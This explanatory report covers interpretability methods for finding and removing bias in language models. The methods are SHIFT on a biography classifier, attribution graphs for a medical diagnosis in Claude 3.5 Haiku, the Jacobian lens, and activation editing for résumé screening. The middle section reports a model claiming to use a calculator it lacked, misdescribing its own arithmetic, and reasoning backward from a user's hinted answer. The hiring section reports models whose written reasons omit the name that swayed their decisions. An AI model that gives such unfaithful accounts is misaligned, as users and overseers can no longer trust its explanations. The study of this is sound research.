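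One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Many of the rest detected gendered pronouns or names. In total, the researchers judged 55 features irrelevant and set them to zero whenever the classifier ran.

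The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers would be correct if its task were to predict gender, so a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. The last column gives profession accuracy for the group the classifier got wrong most often.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
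|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck (20 keywords) | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT (55 features ablated, chosen by hand) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

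Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also show how accuracy changed for people who fitted the gender stereotype and for those who didn't. The original classifier correctly labeled about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, accuracy fell to roughly 92% for the first pair of groups and rose to roughly 84% for the second.

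Retraining recovered part of that loss. Marks and colleagues retrained only the final classifier, on the same misleading biographies, and it didn't go back to sorting by gender. Presumably the activations retained too little gender information for it to relearn the old rule.

The concept bottleneck is the most interesting rival method because it is far simpler than SHIFT and also needs no balanced data. A person picks twenty keywords, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and the classifier receives only the similarity of each biography to each keyword. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 67.7%. SHIFT did better, but it required training autoencoders first.

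Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the neurons, accuracy for the worst group was only 41.5%. Using the balanced data to pick features gave the same average accuracy as using their own judgement, but lower accuracy for the worst group. So their judgement worked at least as well here as the labels it replaced.

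I expect that deleting pronouns and first names from the biographies would also greatly reduce the classifier's reliance on gender, because many of the 55 features detected them. The comparison doesn't include this method.

That shortcut only works if somebody already suspects gender, whereas SHIFT is supposed to reveal problems nobody has thought of. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the people who judged the features had also built the misleading training set. A stricter test would use judges who didn't know what was wrong with the data.

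The autoencoders miss between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can interpret that part. Small circuits can leave out much more. In a grammar task from the same paper, a circuit of 86 nodes, small enough to label by hand, accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. For the biographies, though, the gender accuracy of 54% suggests that the 55 features accounted for most of the classifier's reliance on gender, at least on this test set.

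Raters also found the features fairly intelligible, giving the most influential ones an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. But the raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and someone without that background, such as a nurse, might find the same material much harder to follow.

### Side effects in larger models

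Marks and colleagues tested the edited classifier on one task. Anyone deploying it would also want to know whether such an edit damages anything else and whether it still works after the model is updated. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (*Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, 2025) studied both questions in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-2, a model with about 6.5 billion parameters. They used attribution patching to rank edges, the connections between components, by their influence on stereotyped completions of sentences such as "Afghan people are so".

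They conclude that bias is highly localised, but their figures support this only weakly. To lower their measure of bias by 90%, they had to ablate 40% of the top edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. The measure adds up the probabilities of positive or male words, so it would also fall if the ablation wrecked the model.

The important edges weren't stable either. For nationality bias, adding "As expected," before the sentence produced a largely different set. Further training on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality, also changed the edges, although the researchers report that the bias stayed the same. They show the effect of further training only for nationality, so gender bias might behave differently.

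To reduce the bias, Chandna and colleagues replaced the values on the top edges with values from a neutral or corrupted text. They then tested the models on recognising names in text and on judging whether sentences are acceptable English. Performance fell in nearly every case, but by very different amounts. In GPT-2 Small, one intervention cut nationality bias by 36% but lowered performance on both tasks by more than 20%. In Llama-2, another cut it by 35% and barely lowered performance. Some of the drop may come from the method, since the replacement values for the acceptability task came from copies of the sentences with every noun changed to "XYZ".

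An edge can carry many kinds of information at once, so removing one can affect other tasks. Features are finer units than edges. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether ablating features could reduce stereotypes while leaving a model able to recognise demographic groups. Aaron Mueller also co-wrote the SHIFT paper. Their main model, Gemma-2-9B, has about 130 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M.

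The researchers gave the model lists of eight words and had it put a label after each. For first names, the label was the person's likely race or gender, which counted as legitimate recognition. For professions, the same labels could only reflect stereotypes. They measured stereotyping by how far the labels departed from an even distribution, and ablated the 100 features with the largest estimated effects in each layer.

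Ablating the features behind the race labels for names reduced stereotyping by race by 34%, while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. Ablating the equivalent gender features reduced stereotyping by just 6% and slightly raised accuracy on names. An even spread of answers is a questionable ideal, because a model that answered at random would achieve it. But the researchers also ablated the features behind the gender labels for professions, then tested the model on sentences where it had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. In the 240 sentences that contradicted a stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6%, which random answers could not explain.

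Other results were much worse. Ablating the features with the largest effects on education labels made those labels 75% more skewed, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. Removing features that merely correlated with the labels worked better for education. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every ablation for race increased racial stereotyping. A deployer that tested only one prompt format could easily have reported a success.

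### What the deployer could disclose

Suppose a professional directory uses the biography classifier to decide where to list people. On the evidence from SHIFT, it could publish this statement:

"We trained our classifier on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and it learned mainly to tell men from women. We disabled 55 internal features that our reviewers judged irrelevant to profession. In a test with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24% to 76%, and to 89% after retraining."

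Most readers could understand this, and an auditor could check it. However, the percentages come from an ordinary outside test. The mechanistic work adds the cause of the errors and a way to fix them. But SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody has balanced data. In those cases, the directory could not report the percentages, only which features it had removed and why.

A professor whom the directory had listed as a nurse would want to know why her biography was misclassified. The directory could estimate each feature's effect on that text and tell her if the classifier had relied on "she" and "her". If the directory let her run the classifier, she could confirm this by changing the pronouns. The explanation would give her grounds to demand a correction, but not a sensible way to rewrite her biography.

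The directory could say that reliance on gender fell in a particular version of the classifier, on a particular test, but it should not claim that the classifier is free of gender bias. Shan and Mueller's results are a reason to name the task and the prompt format as well. The directory would have to repeat the work after retraining the language model.

The statement also depends on what the reviewers consider relevant to a profession. A feature for maternity wards, for instance, would be real evidence that someone is a nurse, but it would probably also be more common in women's biographies. Reviewers might disagree about whether to keep it for accuracy or remove it for fairness. The statement also depends on the autoencoder, which determines which features the reviewers see. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes circuits for the same biography task built with two different autoencoders,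 one general and one specialised.

Some features may be hard to judge. Several of the influential features that Shan and Mueller could interpret responded to dates, technical terms or programming code, with no obvious link to race or gender. They suspect that the model associates formal language with certain groups. The features might also help the model keep to the rigid list format, since ablating the most influential features made its output noticeably less well formed on average. A reviewer who sees only that a feature responds to dates can't tell which explanation is right.

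The directory could make these judgements easier to challenge by publishing all 67 features, with example passages and the reason for each decision. It could also have a second set of reviewers judge the features without knowing the first set's answers. It could then report how much the second set's choices change the accuracy for each group of people.

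## A diagnosis traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The biography classifier made a single judgement, professor or nurse, but medical advice usually takes several steps, from the symptoms to a suspected disease and then to what the doctor should do next. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a way to trace such steps for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

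One prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are mildly raised. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", and the second most likely was "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. After answering, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia.

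But the prompt never mentions preeclampsia, and the model wrote the word only after it had chosen its question. The written answer would look the same under two explanations. The model may have inferred the diagnosis first and then picked a symptom that would confirm it, or it may have learned that questions about eyesight tend to follow descriptions of pregnant women with high blood pressure, and added the diagnosis afterwards.

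### How to make an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder could show that an activation contains the concept of preeclampsia, but not how earlier features produced it. This is hard to trace through the neurons because one feature usually involves many of them, each with its own threshold. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way to avoid this problem. While an autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, a transcoder takes the activation that goes into a layer's neurons and predicts what they will add to it, using only a few active features at a time.

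Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and at every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the strengths of its features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted contribution of that layer's neurons. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises errors and the use of many features.

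The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. It misses part of what the neurons do, with a normalised error of 21.7%. When a transcoder replaced all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

To study one prompt, they therefore fill the gaps. They record the difference between the transcoder's prediction and what the neurons really added, and put it back as an error term. They also freeze the attention weights, and the rescaling step, at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

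$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The strength of the source feature is $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input. With invented figures, the input to a preeclampsia feature might add up like this:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| High blood pressure | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Liver enzymes | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
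| Headache | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |

The total is 3.8. If the threshold is 2, the preeclampsia feature is active with a strength of 3.8. Without the pregnancy feature's contribution of 2.0, the total would be 1.8, which is below the threshold, so the preeclampsia feature's strength would fall from 3.8 to 0. The error term's contribution of 0.3 is unexplained because nobody can interpret that term.

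An attribution graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and likely output, and an edge for every such contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the edges into each node so that their absolute sizes sum to one, which gives a matrix $S$ of shares, and add up the influence along paths of every length:

$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I - S)^{-1} - I$$

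Suppose the preeclampsia features supply 80% of the input to the visual-symptom features, which supply 50% of the input to the answer. If the preeclampsia features also supply 20% of the answer's input directly, their total influence on the answer is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 60%. Pruning removes nodes with little influence on the answer. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

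Hundreds of nodes often remain. After labelling the features, the researchers group those that play a similar role. Some of the features for preeclampsia respond mainly to the word itself, others to its symptoms or to any discussion of the condition, and the diagram shows them all as one box. The researchers grouped the features by hand because no automatic clustering method they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

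The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, since the transcoder may compute the same output in a different way. To test it, the researchers intervene in the original model, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. They then check whether later features and the output change as the diagram predicts. They fix the labels and groups before measuring anything, but they usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. A successful test therefore shows that the features can change the output, but is weaker evidence of how much they normally affect it.

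### From symptoms to a follow-up question

In the graph for the pregnant patient, the features for her condition and symptoms feed into the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes by far the most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features feed into features for symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis, including the model's two most likely answers. The graph also contains features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause pain in the same place as preeclampsia.

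When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off too. The most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of an inflamed gallbladder, which was the other disease in the graph. The model's question was still sensible, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the model. This is good evidence that the diagnosis came before the question and helped to determine it.

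A stricter test for this patient would be to replace the features for preeclampsia with features for meningitis and see whether the model produces a question about a rash. It did so in another of the researchers' cases, a young woman with a fever, a stiff neck and confusion. The researchers made a similar swap for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

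The pregnant patient is a textbook case, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, and some of their other graphs are messier. For a woman with an unusually severe headache, the model asked about neck stiffness. The graph for this case contains features for bleeding around the brain, which is a good reason to ask about neck stiffness, but it also contains features for meningitis, which wasn't particularly likely.

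In the case of a 45-year-old man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about chest pain. That question is excellent for distinguishing heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the man's symptoms contributed only weakly to the model's features for acute coronary syndrome, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed the two diagnoses against each other. They found that it seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

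### The model's own account

The model's written rationale for the pregnant patient matches the graph on the diagnosis but omits the gallbladder. A doctor who read only the rationale would not have been seriously misled.

The same model describes its arithmetic much less accurately. It correctly gives 36 + 59 as 95, but when the researchers asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

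The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and leads to a feature for numbers near 92. In the other, which handles the last digits, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Interventions mostly support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is roughly the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside explicit addition problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted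 year changed to 1998.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by a different process, which need not produce the method people describe.

The false explanation still has some value, because it is a correct argument for 95 that anyone can check. A doctor often needs reasons that would support a diagnosis, however it was produced. But the explanation is a poor guide to the model's likely mistakes. Someone who believed it would watch for forgotten carries, whereas the real mechanism could also fail by misjudging the rough size of the sum.

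The model wrote both of these explanations after its answer, so they can't have influenced it, whereas a chain of thought comes first and can influence the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in the same model. In a faithful one, the model wrote that it would use the square root of 64 to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it did.

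The cosine of 23,423 was too hard for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one run, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, but it is incomplete, so the researchers can't rule one out. In another run, the problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. The model worked backwards from this hint, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its answer away from 0.8.

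The researchers also varied the hint. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at the answer the user had suggested, while in the square root problem the model always found the right one. This test can be run without a graph, but the graph also shows how the model got to 0.8. A hospital could run a similar test by adding a wrong "suspected diagnosis" to a set of cases and checking whether the model's reasoning ends at that diagnosis.

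### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method had worked on them. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Nobody can tell from a handful of medical cases how often the method would work on real patients.

One reason for failure is that the graph takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph showed little more than that the model answered "B" because of features on the token "B". It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Medical exam questions are often multiple choice too, so the graph would probably leave out the most interesting step there as well.

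The error terms can also hide the explanation. When a request for malicious software was written with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and typos, though a model may have seen enough of these in training to handle them better.

The graph shows only active features, which may be its most serious gap for doctors. A disease does not appear if nothing activated its feature or if another feature suppressed it. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but they must first suspect that it matters.

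The analysis also takes skilled labour. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but needs more time for the interventions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the time at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The preeclampsia prompt has fewer than fifty words, and a hospital record may have thousands. Each graph also starts from a single output token, so a paragraph of advice would require many graphs.

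*Circuit Tracing* warned that a cross-layer transcoder can merge steps that the model takes separately. A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder gave the right outputs but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The penalty on active features can encourage this. If one feature for "pregnant with high blood pressure" can write directly to the later layers, the transcoder may not learn a separate feature for the diagnosis. The paper also offers preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

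This failure removes intermediate steps from the graph, so it gives no particular reason to doubt the preeclampsia features, which appear in the graph and passed an intervention test. It matters more when a graph connects the symptoms directly to the answer, because the model may have represented a diagnosis that the transcoder left out.

### Reading intermediate concepts as words

A newer method avoids both the transcoder and the labelling. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it disposes the model to write, now or later. They measure how a small change in the activation at one layer affects the final activation, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

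$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers every position $t$ in the text and every position $t'$ from $t$ onward. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ converts it into the form the final layer uses, so the model's ordinary word weights can score it.

In an invented example, a middle layer's activation is (1, 0), and $J_\ell$ turns it into (0.2, 0.9). If "spider" has the weights (0, 2) and "eight" has (2, 0), their scores are 1.8 and 0.4, so "spider" comes first. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and would give "spider" a score of 0 and "eight" a score of 2.

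The researchers tested the lens on later Claude models with questions such as how many legs the web-spinning animal has. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

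Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In one experiment, they built probes for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each probe's direction into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping only the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping only the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

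The "global workspace" of the title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small selection of information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

Researchers still have to intervene on a word in the list to show that it matters. When they gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared in the list there too. Information can also affect the output without appearing in the list. A model that broke its lines at the right width had no numbers in its list until someone asked about the width.

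These results may help explain why a model can report one of its steps and misdescribe another. In the Spanish experiment, the model's report and its flexible reasoning both depended on the J-space, while routine continuation did not. A suspected disease could be a concept that a model can both use and name, while looking up last digits could be routine. This is conjecture, because the experiments used different tasks and newer models than the two examples from 2025. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 in the right order, but these don't show how the model calculated each one.

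A doctor would find a list of words much easier to read than a graph, but the list would not show which symptoms had led to which disease. The basic lens also covers only words that form a single token. Many disease names probably don't, although the researchers describe extensions for longer names. Others can try the method on open models, as *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, does with a small example.

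### What a clinician could use

A clinician can judge whether a chain of medical steps makes sense if someone translates the graph into plain language. For the pregnant patient, the translation might read: "The model's leading diagnosis was preeclampsia, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. It also represented gallbladder disease as a possibility. It suggested asking about her vision because visual disturbances would support preeclampsia." A doctor could then recheck the blood pressure and make sure someone rules out gallbladder disease.

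*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) would help her less because its findings are less specific. It maps roughly where five models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs, and reports that Llama 3.3-70B processes most of its medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. A developer might use this to decide where to intervene in the model, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do for a patient.

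Much of what the graph offers a clinician also has a cheaper substitute:

| Clinician's question | Attribution graph | Cheaper check |
|---|---|---|
| Which findings led to the suspected diagnosis? | Pregnancy, then blood pressure | Remove each finding and run the model again |
| Which alternatives did the model represent? | Gallbladder and bile duct disorders | Ask the model for alternatives |
| Why did it overlook a particular disease? | No answer unless someone adds the inactive features | Add a typical sign of the disease and run the model again |
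| Is the diagnosis right? | No answer | Examine the patient and test her urine |

The graph has the clearest advantage in the second row, because it shows what the model represented while it was answering. A model asked to list alternatives may just generate a plausible list, as it generated a plausible account of its addition. In the first row, the graph also shows that the findings affected the answer through the diagnosis, which deleting the findings one at a time would not show.

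A doctor treating this patient could not wait two hours for a graph. It would be more realistic for a hospital's specialists to review graphs for a sample of cases before deployment and look for unsound shortcuts. They would need the developer's help with a closed model such as Claude. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a free library that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, so a hospital running one could trace its own cases. Lindsey and colleagues hope such steps could supplement clinicians' expertise, but they warn against relying on a model's medical answers without a human expert.

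The patient, by contrast, needs to know what the doctor suspects, how dangerous it is and what happens next, and the doctor can tell her this without mentioning features. She could act on only one part of the translation, the list of facts that mattered, because she might notice that her record gives the wrong week of pregnancy or another patient's blood pressure.

She would have more reason to care about the mechanism if the model had missed her preeclampsia and she had come to harm. An expert investigating the failure would need the exact prompt and the same version of the model, and would look for features that should have been active but weren't. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts in such cases. The expert could compare the patient's record with a similar one for which the model did suspect preeclampsia, find the features that were active only for the similar record,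 and test whether activating them on the patient's record would have changed the advice.

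## Résumé screening: race and gender inside hiring models

A standard way to test for discrimination in hiring is to send employers pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the name. In an American experiment published in 2004, White-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. A larger experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies, published in 2022, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put 14 language models in the employer's place. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference.

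These results may not carry over to the software that employers use. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Comparing two groups can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name.

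### How company details brought out a gap

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that the usual bias tests were too simple. They took 111 real IT résumés, varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked a model to decide whether to interview each candidate.

Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. The second prohibited discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups, and the third told the model to check its hidden assumptions. The longest set out principles of fair hiring and warned against favouring any group.

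Without further context, the four instructions mostly worked. Averaged over them, the racial gap was at most 2 points in every model, although GPT-4o already favoured women by almost 4. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might.

Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 12 when the prompt included Meta's description. Under the third instruction, Mistral chose 51% of the candidates with Black-sounding names and 36% of those with White-sounding names, on the same résumés. Even with the longest instruction, which included a warning against such bias, the gap was 13 points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had average gaps of 7 to 9 points. Every substantial bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

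The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page, which had been the obvious explanation. A description of Palantir, for a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking the models for brief reasons before the decision eliminated the racial gap in Gemini and reduced it from 6.6 to 3.9 points in GPT-4o. When the researchers added a rule that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview, the gaps grew to 7.4 points in Gemini and 4.6 in GPT-4o. An employer could catch such gaps by running the paired test on its own prompt, but would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the wording.

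### Reasons that never mention race

A recruiter may not be able to detect the bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the conditions with a clear gap in outcomes.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out a longer chain of thought, favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and its decision on 63 résumés changed when the name and pronoun did. None of the reasoning it wrote for those 63 acknowledged the name or the pronoun.

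One résumé belonged to an IT specialist with about twenty years' experience, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the candidate got an interview, and the model's explanation described the skills as transferable despite the government background and the résumé's clumsy format. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the candidate and gave the same background and format as reasons. Either explanation would look reasonable if read alone, much like the justifications that Veldanda's models produced for opposite decisions.

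The 63 cases may not all reflect racial or gender bias, because the decision on a borderline résumé may flip after any small change in the text. The evidence of bias is the overall gap of 10 to 11 points. The written reasons were still unfaithful in every case, because they left out the only thing that had changed.

Human review may not help much. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred one race. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

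Karvonen and Marks also looked for the missing factor in the activations. When models wrote reasons first, tracing influence back from about 70% of the way through the network revealed features related to race and gender more clearly than tracing it back from the output. This suggests that a model may process a candidate's race or gender without writing about it. The researchers call the work exploratory because they had few models and many choices about how to analyse them.

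### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations. They used affine concept editing, which other researchers had developed to study refusals. The technique sets every activation to the same neutral value along a chosen direction.

The first two steps compute a difference of means, with one refinement. At each layer, $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the average activations for two groups, such as candidates with White-sounding and Black-sounding names. Karvonen and Marks computed these averages from invented decision scenarios rather than the résumés, so that they could use the résumés to test whether the edit worked on unfamiliar text.

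The refinement is to divide each number in the difference by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of that number across texts. They then rescale the whole to length 1:

$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The third step finds the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

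$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

Finally, while the model runs, the edit shifts each activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose each activation has two numbers, which average (3, 6) for White-sounding names and (1, 6) for Black-sounding ones. The difference is (2, 0). If the first number has a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by it gives (4, 0), and rescaling to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). The groups' average projections onto this direction are 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. A candidate at (2.8, 7) is 0.8 above the midpoint and moves to (2, 7), while one at (1.3, 4) moves up to (2, 4). The second number, which might represent experience, doesn't change.

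Dividing by $\sigma$ matters when several numbers differ between the groups. If the second number also differed by 2 but had a standard deviation of 5, the scaled difference would be (4, 0.4). The direction would still point almost entirely along the first number, where a difference of 2 is unusual.

Ordinary ablation would have set the first number to 0 for both candidates, which is typical of neither group. In early trials, this damaged some models, including Gemma-3, so badly that they could no longer give valid answers. The later layers are more likely to have received the midpoint value before.

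Karvonen and Marks applied the race and gender edits together, at every layer and token. Afterwards, the activations barely differ between candidates along those two directions. The model could still represent race or gender along another direction, so only a test of its decisions can show whether the edit worked.

### What the edit changed

The edit requires access to the activations, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on the four open models. The table shows their results with Meta's description in the prompt. The first two columns of figures show the racial gap in points, averaged over the four instructions. The third shows the largest gap by race or gender that remained under any one instruction. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

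| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Largest gap left | Candidates accepted | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.48 |

The average gaps are very small partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured White candidates by 2.7 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 0.5 to 1.8 points under the others. The researchers' claim that the remaining bias is always below 2.5% is true only of the averages. In the same model, the gap in favour of women under the third instruction grew from 3.6 points to 5.4, but this is a change from 8 decisions to 12 out of 222, which could easily be chance.

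The edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. Before the edit, the model accepted about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes primarily to the correction of the bias, but correction alone would presumably put the common rate somewhere between the two old ones. When the prompt included a description of General Motors and the top-10% rule, the acceptance rate under one instruction rose from 56% to 80%, even though the rule should admit only one candidate in ten.

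Before the edit, Mistral accepted about 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates for interviews. Afterward, it accepted 33% of each. The edit closed the gap by reducing interviews for Black candidates, without increasing them for White candidates. An employer that reported only the gap would hide this from the people it affected.

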